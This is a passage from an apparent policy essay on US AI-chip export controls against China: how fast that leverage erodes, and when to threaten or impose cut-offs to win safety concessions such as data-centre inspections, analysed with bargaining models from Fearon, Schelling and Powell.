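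### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics say the controls helped create the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chip development correlates closely with stronger American controls, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods Chinese developers have published. Chinese companies have little reason to put up with Huawei's software if they can buy Nvidia's chips, so the controls plausibly give Huawei paying customers who help it fix the problems.

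The opposing view is that Beijing already wanted independence and the controls made it more expensive. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan called for more domestic production. Camba adds that Chinese companies have often learned from foreign suppliers and then displaced them, as Huawei and ZTE did in telecoms equipment. If so, open sales of chips and equipment might have helped China become self-sufficient sooner.

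Individual chip performance gives the second view some support. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. China therefore started catching up before October 2022. Epoch AI's newer projection has the gap growing to roughly 17.5 times by 2027. The two comparisons may not measure performance in the same way, so the change could be smaller than it looks, but it is hard to see any acceleration in China's catching up.

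Both sides can be partly right, because companies can spend more on research and still make less progress. If controls raise Chinese research spending by 50% but the loss of foreign tools makes each yuan half as productive, progress still falls by a quarter. So the finding by Clayton and colleagues that Chinese companies spend more on research cannot settle the question.

A correlation between controls and Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls sped it up, since Washington may tighten its rules because China is advancing. The timing of orders, hiring and state funding would be better evidence. If the controls sped up progress, all three should jump soon after a new rule, beyond what companies had already planned. Researchers could also compare China's work on its own EUV and DUV machines, since it has had no legal access to foreign EUV machines since 2019 but could still buy many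 DUV machines. They could check whether work on each departed from its earlier trend when the rules changed, allowing for EUV machines being much harder to build.

Researchers can also look at whether customers return to Nvidia when its chips become available again. If they do, the controls mostly shifted purchases temporarily, but the loss is more lasting if they stay with Huawei at similar prices. Beijing limits purchases of American chips, so researchers would need to separate what companies prefer from what officials let them buy.

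The evidence so far suggests that how fast the leverage wears out depends on the product. The bans almost certainly gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. In lithography, after seven years without EUV machines, China has a prototype and a weak light source but no commercial production. This fits the view that the controls made a goal Beijing already had harder to reach.

### Losses that governments may not be able to reverse

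Leverage over chips is useful for safety only while controlling chips still restrains AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development by controlling chips. He assumes an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computation, moves large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would make the limit ineffective. He identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement costly or impossible, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

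| Barnett's grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can operate autonomously |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
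| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The losses in the top row all involve software or knowledge. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, and a government cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett says a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use would mean watching many more places.

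The grades are Barnett's judgments, and he gives no probabilities or dates. They still help a government decide what to ask for. A rival that refuses inspectors today may change its mind under pressure, but its agreement will achieve less if nobody can find the chips by then. Barnett argues that governments will probably get no clear warning before such a point and should act early. He mostly recommends preparation, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, which a government can do without imposing a cut-off.

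He also recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, to keep production in a few factories that monitors can watch. Cutting China off risks encouraging it to build a separate supply chain, which would be hard to monitor without Beijing's consent. The lithography record suggests that the controls have delayed such a supply chain more than they have encouraged it.

### Algorithms that need less computing power

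Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The requirement therefore drops tenfold in about 25 months at the low rate and in less than seven months at the high rate. If a control left a developer with a tenth of the chips it needed for some dangerous ability, it could delay that ability by about two years or by little more than half a year, even if the developer never obtained another chip.

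In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

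A run of 10^26 operations is large but within China's reach. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, roughly 32,000 of them could finish the run in three months. Chinese companies own the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100s. Current chip controls therefore cannot prevent a single run of this size, although a Chinese developer with worse algorithms might need more computation to get the same result.

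*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold at that level could miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt it competitively and that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

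In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous models. Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more than 10^26.

Progress may also have sped up since the studies behind Barnett's range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. They found that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models and one test set drawn from the company's own code, and do not by themselves show how much of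 the change came from better algorithms rather than more chips.

Chip controls can also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In that model, a developer that loses 90% of its research compute makes progress about 65% more slowly. But the model covers only what a developer discovers for itself, and a Chinese developer can also copy published methods.

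Some of those methods help only large developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Measurements from frontier companies may therefore overstate how much a better algorithm helps someone with a small hidden cluster.

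How much leverage Washington loses to better algorithms depends on its aim. If it wants to keep a rival below a fixed level of ability, every better algorithm the rival obtains reduces the number of chips the rival needs to reach that level. If it wants to stay ahead, the loss is smaller, because American developers can use the same algorithm on many more chips. A government seeking a safety concession should be more concerned about the fixed level, since a dangerous model is still dangerous when another country has a better one.

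### Why chip leverage may outlast rare earths

China's leverage over minerals is also wearing out. Camba asks whose leverage would last longer if the United States cut off all chips and China cut off all rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. He favours the United States on all five dimensions he compares.

He starts with durability, or how long the pressure stays effective. A rare-earth cut-off raises prices, which makes new mines and refineries worth building, and several projects in allied countries could be operating by the early 2030s. He thinks chip controls last longer because they keep Chinese companies from learning from the most advanced products.

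Replaceability is how easily the target can find another source. The United States, Australia and Brazil have large rare-earth reserves, and Western companies developed the main refining methods decades ago. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium are harder to replace because China refines nearly all of them. By comparison, American and allied companies control roughly 90% of chipmaking equipment, which China has struggled to copy.

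Precision is the ability to hurt the target without hurting oneself. China's own magnet makers need the materials a ban would restrict, and the benchmark price of one important oxide rose about 40% in August 2025 after a shipment disruption. American rules can set an exact performance limit and leave slower chips on sale.

Camba uses "feedback" to mean how using leverage affects its later strength. Chinese pressure has led Western governments to pay for alternatives, while worldwide chip sales fund the next generation of American chips. The last dimension, sustainability, is whether the holder can bear the burdens that come with the leverage. China's refineries cause serious pollution and face rising expenses. American chip companies have plenty of capital, though Camba acknowledges that the controls depend on allied cooperation.

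The comparison is probably right that China's leverage over rare earths wears out faster than American leverage over chipmaking machines, but it exaggerates the difference. Camba calls rare earths a "single-use weapon", yet Chinese controls still shut down some American factories in 2025, 15 years after a dispute with Japan in which prices rose perhaps tenfold. If allied refineries open in the early 2030s and Chinese immersion machines reach large-scale use in the mid-2030s, American leverage over DUV machines would outlast China's over rare earths by only a few years, though leverage over EUV machines would last longer.

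Two of the American advantages also depend partly on selling to China. Camba says that sales of slower chips keep Chinese companies dependent, and that Chinese purchases help pay for American research. Both effects would end if Washington pushed its controls to the limit, the case he set out to examine. He also leaves out algorithms, which let developers do more with the chips they have.

Leverage that fades quickly can still win a concession. Camba himself notes that Beijing's threats got the United States to pause a rule that extended export controls to companies' foreign affiliates. A government under pressure over rare earths may be able to outlast that pressure, but its factories could close before new refineries open.

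### Indicators to watch

Some of the indicators below cover different parts of F (the share of the target's needs that it can meet without the holder's permission), and the others cover how much computing power the target needs.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chip output | Growth of a domestic substitute | Stockpiled foreign dies and memory can inflate it, and peak speed ignores memory and software |
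| Huawei's revenue and Nvidia's share of Chinese sales | Customers changing supplier | Both depend on prices and official orders, and leave out smuggled, rented and previously installed chips |
| Lithography announcements | Progress towards domestic equipment | A prototype may be many years from reliable production |
| Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory | Whether the main bottleneck is easing | Early products may be too slow or too often defective for the best AI chips |
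| Seizures of smuggled chips | The size and routes of the trade | Seizures can rise because enforcement improved |
| Chinese rentals of foreign computing power | Access without imports | Customers can rent through intermediaries |
| The largest Chinese data centres | Whether one developer can train a frontier model | Operators can hide sites, or split a training run across several |
| Computation needed for a given ability | Wear from better algorithms | Companies choose what to disclose, and gains at large scale may not help small clusters |

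Sales figures alone can wrongly suggest that American leverage over chips has gone. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports growth from $7.5 billion in 2025 and quotes Nvidia's chief executive confirming that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. But Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, which suggests that Chinese customers bought what they could get.

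Official and leaked schedules need similar caution. CSIS passed on reports that Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometre production with its own EUV technology by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. As of August 2026 the Chinese EUV prototype had not made a chip.

The target can also influence what outsiders see. CSIS expects China to hide both weaknesses and strengths, and warns that Washington may discover major advances one to two years late. During a negotiation, Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate its progress, because a government may trade its leverage for a small concession if it thinks that leverage is nearly gone. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence than a new roadmap, if outsiders could confirm which chips the developer used.

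## Why a threat can be worth more than carrying it out

A cut-off usually hurts both sides. The target loses supplies, and the government that imposes it loses sales, risks retaliation and gives the target a reason to adapt. If both governments know how much the cut-off would hurt each of them, there should be some deal that both prefer to it, and a believable threat may be enough to reach that deal.

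### The bargaining range

This argument comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight for the whole sum, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

The same reasoning works for a chip cut-off. Suppose Washington wants inspectors in China's large data centres. Each percentage point of Chinese computing capacity under inspection is worth 1 point to the United States and loses China 1 point. Both governments expect that a cut-off would end with 40% of capacity under inspection, after the United States had lost 10 points and China 25. Washington would prefer any deal above 30% to the cut-off, which would leave it with a net gain of 30 points (40 −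 10). Beijing would prefer any deal below 65%, because the cut-off would lose it 40 points from inspections and another 25 from the missing chips. The bargaining range is therefore between 30% and 65%.

A threat can be worth more than the measure itself. In this example, which uses invented numbers, carrying out the cut-off is worth 30 points to Washington. Threatening it could get Washington up to 64 points, and should get it 31 even if it negotiates poorly.

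The range of deals both sides would accept depends on what each would lose without one. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that Belarus would lose over a tenth of its economic activity if its trade with Russia ended, while Russia would lose 0.6% or less. A country in Belarus's position would concede a lot to keep the trade going.

The holder also loses out if carrying out a threat weakens its leverage. If a cut-off would destroy leverage worth another 8 points in later talks, the minimum Washington will accept falls from 30% to 22%. A government anxious to save its leverage will therefore settle for less, and a target that realizes this can hold out for better terms.

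Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide what they are arguing over. Inspections fit this assumption well, because negotiators can vary how many sites are inspected, how large a cluster must be to count and how often inspectors visit. A demand to abandon one particular model is harder to divide, although governments can add something else to the deal, such as lower tariffs.

The range of deals both sides would accept can disappear if the holder wants the cut-off for its own sake, as in denial. If Washington gained 30 points from slowing China, instead of losing 10, it would want at least 70%, and Beijing would still refuse anything above 65%.

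### Schelling on power held in reserve

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, contrasts brute force, which takes something, with the power to hurt, which makes someone hand it over. Brute force has to be used to achieve anything, but the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because people give in to avoid future pain.

He adds that force alone can only accomplish things that need no cooperation. A fighter can knock a man out, but making a man walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he moves his own legs. A chip cut-off can slow Chinese AI training without Beijing's cooperation, but inspections would require Chinese officials to keep opening buildings and handing over records.

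In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling describes a case that resembles a modern export control. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France warned that it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Truman had several advantages that a government threatening China over AI would lack. The French could not develop a substitute for the supplies, and everyone could see whether the troops had left.

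Successes like this are easy to miss. Columbia Business School's *Identifying the Response to Pressure* points out that many threats are never carried out because the target complies, so they leave little visible evidence. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) searched for threats that brought compliance without any formal action. A list of imposed sanctions would omit those threats.

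Schelling also recognizes that a threat works only if the target expects the pain, and that governments often have to inflict some of it before the target believes them. A developer that has received every chip shipment on time despite several warnings of a cutoff will reasonably doubt the next warning.

### Why governments carry out threats anyway

Only Beijing knows how many chips Chinese companies have stockpiled, and only Washington knows how much retaliation it would tolerate. Suppose Washington cannot tell whether a cut-off would leave China 25 points worse off or, because of hidden stockpiles, only 5. Beijing would accept inspection of up to 64% of its capacity if the loss is 25 points and up to 44% if it is 5.

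If Washington demands 44%, it gets 44% either way. If it demands 64% and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it has an even chance of getting 64% or a cut-off worth 30%, for an average of 47%. The tougher demand is the better bet, even though it may lead to a cut-off that neither side wanted. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

Washington would learn little from Beijing's claims about its stockpiles, because China would have every reason to make the same claims if its warehouses were empty. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making such announcements, the other side should make the same demand whatever it hears. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the warnings had little effect on German leaders, who had expected some bluster from St Petersburg.

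Real proof can reveal information that an opponent could use. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its forces were much better than the Russians believed, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A government with smuggled chips has a similar problem, because showing them to inspectors could expose the routes that supplied them.

The two sides may also disagree about how a cut-off would end. If Washington expects to get 70% inspection and Beijing expects to concede only 20%, Washington will refuse anything below 60% and Beijing anything above 45%. Experts disagree by years about when China will make its own advanced lithography machines, so the two governments' expectations could easily differ this much.

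Talks do not always fix this. Powell notes that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more certain that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Negotiations over AI could likewise reveal that one side would rather have a lead than any agreement.

### Acting early because power is shifting

Governments can fail to agree even when they know everything about each other, because neither can trust the other to keep a promise after its position improves. Fearon uses this to explain preventive wars, in which a state attacks before its rival grows too strong. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later.

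Powell works out how big the shift has to be. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. A fight would permanently destroy 20% of those benefits, and the winner would take the rest. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now would get it an average of 48 a year (60% of 80). If it waits, its chance falls to 30%. Its rival will then have a 70% chance and insist on at least 56 a year (70% of 80), leaving the declining state no more than 44.

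An even split would be better than a fight for both states, but the rising state will not keep to it once it can get 56. Even if it offered the whole 100 in the first year, a patient opponent would still prefer to fight. In general, bargaining breaks down when what the rising state can win by fighting is about to grow by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. Here it grows by 24, from 32 to 56, while peace saves 20. If the declining state's chance fell only to 40%, its rival would demand 48 a year instead of 56, so the declining state could keep 52 and would have no reason to fight.

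If its leverage over chips is running out, Washington is in the position of the declining state in Powell's model. It might want to impose a cut-off now, because Beijing cannot guarantee that it will still admit inspectors once Huawei can supply Chinese developers. But a chip cut-off would not by itself lock in Washington's advantage, as winning does in the model, and it may speed up the adaptation Washington fears. Powell's argument fits the ban on EUV lithography machines better, since that ban makes it harder for China to build a substitute. The argument also favours demanding concessions that will still be useful when the leverage has gone, such as a full record of where existing chips are.

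Beijing could reason the same way. If it expects American AI to pull far ahead, or new refineries to weaken its hold on rare earths, it has a reason to use its own leverage early.

Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because that removes the reason to attack it. China might, for instance, place new chip factories under monitoring from the day they open.

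Relief can also shift power. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They avoid war through a series of concessions, as long as each changes the balance of power only gradually. A large enough shift, such as from the loss of a vital mountain pass, can lead to war. This supports selling chips in small lots in return for inspections. An EUV machine is more like the mountain pass, because Chinese engineers could study it as well as use it.

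### Making a threat believable

A chip cut-off would hurt American companies, so Beijing has to judge whether a threat to impose one is a bluff. One way Washington can show that it is serious is to tie its own hands, making it impossible or very difficult to back down. Schelling compares this to an army burning the bridge behind it. A president could announce publicly that exports will stop on a certain date unless China admits inspectors, so that backing down would embarrass him at home. Congress could go further and pass a law that cancels export licences automatically if China refuses.

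Schelling mentions a military precedent for such a law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. But an automatic rule cannot allow for circumstances. If China opened 48 of 50 data centres and disputed the other two, the law might cut it off anyway.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments often tie their own hands. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, he argues that they keep their options open for fear of being dragged into the wrong war. They may tie their hands more readily over trade, because a mistaken chip cut-off would be far less terrible than a mistaken nuclear war. Still, his argument is a good reason to doubt that a president would sign a law he could never waive.

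A government can also show that it is serious by spending money in advance. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this sinking costs, as opposed to tying hands. Washington could stockpile rare earths, for example, or compensate allied companies for the sales they would lose. Such preparations also reduce the cut-off's cost to the United States. If that cost fell from 10 points to 5 in the inspection example, Washington's minimum would rise from 30% to 35%.

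Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, finds a similar double effect in military mobilization, which costs money whether or not war follows and also improves the chance of winning. Leaders in his model may still bluff, so the other side cannot treat mobilization as proof that they intend to fight.

Reputation is easier to invoke but also easy to damage. Schelling argues that a government's commitments depend on one another, so backing out of one discredits the rest. He also warns against making strong commitments over every small issue, because that weakens them. Washington's reversal of its H20 ban in 2025 probably made its later threats to restrict chips less convincing, although the ban had shown that Washington was willing to act.

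Compellence is harder than deterrence in this respect. Schelling says that a government that wants a target to act often has to start applying pressure and keep it up until the target does. Too generous a deadline makes compliance unnecessary. Washington could, for example, suspend one small class of licences to make its threat of a larger cut-off believable. The drawback is that every other Chinese buyer would take the suspension as a warning.

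### When the threat itself starts the adaptation

The case for holding a measure in reserve depends on leverage lasting longer when it isn't used. The main objection is that an open threat gives the target a reason to start preparing immediately, so waiting may preserve very little of that leverage.

*The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) examines sanctions from 1960 to 2009 using a gravity model, a standard statistical method that predicts trade between countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the two sides, as expected, but threatened sanctions increased it. Afesorgbor suggests that businesses may have been stockpiling before the cut-off. That explanation is plausible, but the trade figures alone cannot confirm it, and stockpiling is not the same as finding a new supplier. Stockpiling matters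 more for chips than for food, because a stored chip can run for years.

Some adaptation begins before anyone makes a threat, and it need not be extensive. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying their suppliers in a few key sectors. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where a rival can threaten a trade crisis to extract concessions. In that model, countries can prevent the coercion by setting the right supply targets beforehand, with little restriction on trade. On this view, a country only has to reduce the potential damage enough that the threat is no longer worth making.

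A government preserves more leverage by holding back if the target adapts much more slowly to a threat than to a cut-off. In the earlier example, the target could replace 45% of its supply three years after a cut-off. If it could replace only 25% after three years under an open threat, holding back preserves 20 percentage points of leverage. If it could replace 40%, holding back preserves only 5 points, and the government gives up three years of pressure to keep them.

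China could well adapt more slowly to a threat than to a cut-off, because its developers can keep buying Nvidia's chips instead of putting up with Huawei's software. But Beijing can order companies to buy Chinese, and a threatened target can still use foreign technology to prepare, as China did by stocking up on DUV lithography machines. A threat that leaves the supply open can give the target a reason to build a substitute and the tools to do it. Clayton and colleagues found that firms respond differently to threatened policies and imposed ones, so the effects of past cut-offs are a poor guide to the effects of a threat.

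The objection is strongest for things that a target can store or use to build a substitute, such as chips and lithography machines, and weaker for services. A Chinese developer that expects to lose its American cloud account can look for another provider, but it cannot save up next year's computing time. The same is true of access to a model on its developer's servers, or repairs to a foreign machine. A government that wants to hold a threat over China for a long time should prefer threatening to cut off services like these.

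Washington could also limit early adaptation by making its threat in private, because fewer companies would then know to stockpile. But a president who has said nothing in public can back down without embarrassment, so Beijing has less reason to believe him.

### Unnoticed, threatened and used leverage

Holding leverage in reserve preserves the most when the target has not noticed its vulnerability. Suppose American officials discover that Chinese foundries all depend on one foreign company for an obscure replacement part. As long as nobody in China worries about the part, nobody stockpiles it, and the leverage weakens only through ordinary progress. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) notes that whoever controls a hub that others depend on has a reason to resist its customers' attempts to diversify, but open resistance would draw attention to the dependence.

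However, leverage cannot change a target's behaviour until the target knows about it. Officials should therefore keep quiet about the part until they have a specific demand, and then give Beijing only as long as it needs to comply. Mentioning the part in a speech to look tough would waste much of its value.

A government that openly threatens a measure loses the element of surprise, but the target's companies don't yet have to change suppliers. Waiting can still make sense if those companies are adapting slowly or talks are making progress. The worst case is a threat that drags on while the companies adapt quickly and talks stall, because the target gets time to prepare and begins to suspect that the government won't act.

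Once a government has imposed a measure, the target has less reason to doubt that it would do so again. But the measure would usually hurt the target less the second time, because the target has already started building a substitute. Lifting the measure does not undo that work, as with chip-design software in 2025. For the same reason, a second cut-off does less additional harm to the government's leverage.

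The United States has used most of its leverage over AI chips since 2022. Holding back another restriction on the same chips will not make Chinese buyers feel safe again, so Washington would gain more by offering to ease existing controls than by trying to preserve China's remaining dependence. Restraint preserves more leverage over resources that Chinese developers still use freely, such as computing power rented abroad.

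## Calculating whether to act now or wait

A threat to cut off supplies works only while the cut-off would hurt the target more than giving in would. Until that changes, a government can wait, and it may benefit from waiting if it uses the time to work out a better demand. Two small models, with invented numbers, show how to calculate when a threat stops working and whether waiting before then is worthwhile.

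### When a threat stops working

Suppose Washington threatens to cut off a target's chips unless it accepts inspections. Assume that:

- The cut-off would cost the target 40 units a year at first, and this cost would shrink at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year as the target adapted (wear from use).
- While Washington holds the measure in reserve, that starting cost shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year (passive wear).
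- Accepting inspections would cost the target 40 units in total, whenever it accepts.
- The target knows these numbers and cares as much about future losses as present ones.
- The target believes that Washington would never lift the cut-off if it refused, and would never impose it if it accepted.

If use wears the leverage down at a rate of 0.5 a year, the target's yearly loss falls from 40 units to about 24 after one year and 15 after two. The losses over all future years add up to 40/0.5 = 80 units. The target would rather lose 40 units than 80, so the threat alone is enough today.

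If Washington waits t years before making its demand, the total cost of a cut-off falls to 80e^(−0.2t). It reaches 40 when t = ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years. After that, the target would rather endure the cut-off than admit inspectors, so the cut-off could still slow the target but no longer win the concession.

In general, the last useful date is ln(C/(rK))/p years away, where C is the starting cost per year, K is the cost of conceding, r is the rate of wear from use and p is the rate of passive wear. The table keeps C and K at 40 and varies r and p.

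| Wear from use | Passive wear of 0.1 | Passive wear of 0.2 | Passive wear of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.8 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 1.0 | None | None | None |

In the bottom row, the cut-off would cost the target 40 units in total, the same as conceding, so any delay makes refusal the better choice. Doubt about the threat also leaves less time to act. If the target in the original example thinks there is a 25% chance that Washington is bluffing, it expects to lose 60 units rather than 80, and the last useful date is only two years away.

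Washington can gain time by asking for less. Halving the cost of the concession from 40 units to 20 pushes the date back from 3.5 years to 6.9. If negotiations are likely to be slow, Washington may do better to ask for a register of chips than for inspectors in every data centre.

Waiting can also make a threat stronger. Computing power may become more valuable as AI improves, so losing it would hurt more. If the harm from a cut-off grew by 0.1 a year, this would offset half the passive wear and move the date to 6.9 years. But accepting a limit on training would probably also hurt more, for the same reason. If that harm also grew by 0.1 a year, the date would return to 3.5 years.

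#### After the cut-off begins

Once Washington imposes the cut-off, the faster rate of wear applies. The target's remaining losses fall from 80 units to 40 in ln(2)/0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. A target that holds out longer than that has no reason to give in later.

A target might hold out at first because it doubts that Washington will persist. *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) models a target that adjusts its economy while it learns from experience. In this model, sanctions that fail at first can still work later, but only if the effect of learning outweighs that of adjustment.

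For example, suppose the target initially sees a 40% chance that Washington will keep the cut-off in place and a 60% chance that Washington will drop it almost immediately. The target expects to lose 32 units, so it refuses. If a year later it is 90% sure that Washington will persist, it could still lose about 49 units and expects to lose 44, so it gives in. But if it takes two years to become that sure, it could lose only 29 more units and will refuse even if it is certain. Pressure can fail this way when officials keep suspending and restoring it, because the target adapts while still unsure whether they are serious.

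Some damage may be impossible to avoid. According to van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, a target will eventually comply if the damage that remains after it has fully adjusted is greater than what it gains from misconduct. The first model leaves this out by assuming that the damage shrinks towards zero. Suppose instead that 5 units of damage a year were permanent, and that the target discounts future losses at 10% a year. That permanent damage alone would be equivalent to losing 5/0.1 = 50 units today, more than the 40 units the target would lose by conceding, so the threat would remain effective indefinitely.

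Some evidence suggests that the effect of pressure does shrink. In *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013) estimate that losing oil and gas income would push Iran towards democracy, but that the effect would be significant only for the first two years and would reverse after six to seven, as the economy adjusts. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that the short-run and long-run effects of sanctions can differ greatly, depending on how well the target can reallocate production.

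However, a smooth decline from the first day fits chips poorly, because installed chips would keep running after a cut-off. The damage would grow for a while before adaptation reduced it. Officials would need to estimate the losses for each year and add them up, instead of relying on one starting figure and one rate of decline.

### When waiting is worth the risk

Even if a threat would work today, the government may not yet know what to ask for. The second model assumes that:

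- The leverage works only once. After Washington makes a demand, the target either yields or adapts so fully that no later threat will work.
- The right concession is worth 100 units to Washington, now or in a year, and the wrong one is worth nothing.
- Today there is a 50% chance that Washington's demand is the right one and a 60% chance that the target would yield to it.
- After a year of preparation, there is a 90% chance that the demand is right, but the chance of the target yielding has fallen to 50%.
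- There is a chance h that Washington loses the opportunity during that year, for instance because the target has already trained the model that Washington wanted to prevent.
- These chances are independent of one another, and neither the threat nor a cut-off costs Washington anything.

| Choice | Demand is right | Target yields | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act today | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Wait a year | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45(1 − h) |
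| Wait a year, with faster passive wear | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27(1 − h) |

Waiting is better if 45(1 − h) is greater than 30, which requires h to be below one third. In the last row, the chance of the target yielding will fall to 30% whether or not Washington acts. If h is 0.1, waiting is then worth 24.3 units and acting now is worth 30. Acting now would be better even if Washington were certain to keep the opportunity, because waiting would still be worth only 27.

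The same calculation gives thresholds for the other numbers, keeping h at 0.1. If the demand has a 90% chance of being right after the year of preparation, waiting is better as long as the target's chance of yielding stays above 37%. If the target's chance of yielding will be 50%, the preparation has to raise the chance of making the right demand from 50% to at least 67% for waiting to be better.

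Waiting is worthwhile only if officials use the time to learn something. They could test ways to count chips in a data centre, find out which sites matter or study how much computation a dangerous model needs. According to Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, for example, a cap of 10^26 operations would not have restricted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The case for waiting weakens quickly after the first year, because there is less left to learn. Suppose Washington has waited a year and the chance of the target yielding falls by another sixth in the second, from 50% to about 42%. Even if Washington became certain of its demand, waiting again would be worth at most 42 units, compared with 45 for acting now. Officials who keep waiting for better information should be able to say what they still expect to learn.

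#### Option value

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%.

A factory built now costs $800 and produces widgets worth $1,100 on average, for a gain of $300. But the owner could wait a year and build only if the price rises, in which case the factory would be worth $1,650, a gain of $850 over its cost. Discounting that gain by a year and multiplying it by the 50% chance that the price rises gives $386 today. Waiting is worth $86 more, even though the owner gives up a year of sales.

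Building the factory "kills" the option to wait, as Pindyck puts it, so the owner should count the lost option as part of the cost of building. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) develop this approach in *Investment under Uncertainty*. McDonald and Siegel (1982) find in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under plausible assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

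Once a target has adapted to a coercive measure, a government cannot undo that adaptation by lifting the measure. A cut-off that looks slightly better than doing nothing may therefore still be a mistake if the government could use the same leverage more effectively next year.

Pindyck also explains when not to wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because a year of lost sales would outweigh the value of seeing the new price. Waiting is also worth less if a competitor is about to enter the market or a lease is about to expire. Leverage over AI has both problems, since rivals are building substitutes and the leverage weakens over time even if it isn't used.

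Waiting does not change the price of widgets, but a target of coercion may use the delay to prepare. For AI, waiting can also be as irreversible as acting, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. Option value therefore favours whichever choice keeps more of the important possibilities open, which will sometimes mean acting early.

### Why a coercer may gain by limiting itself

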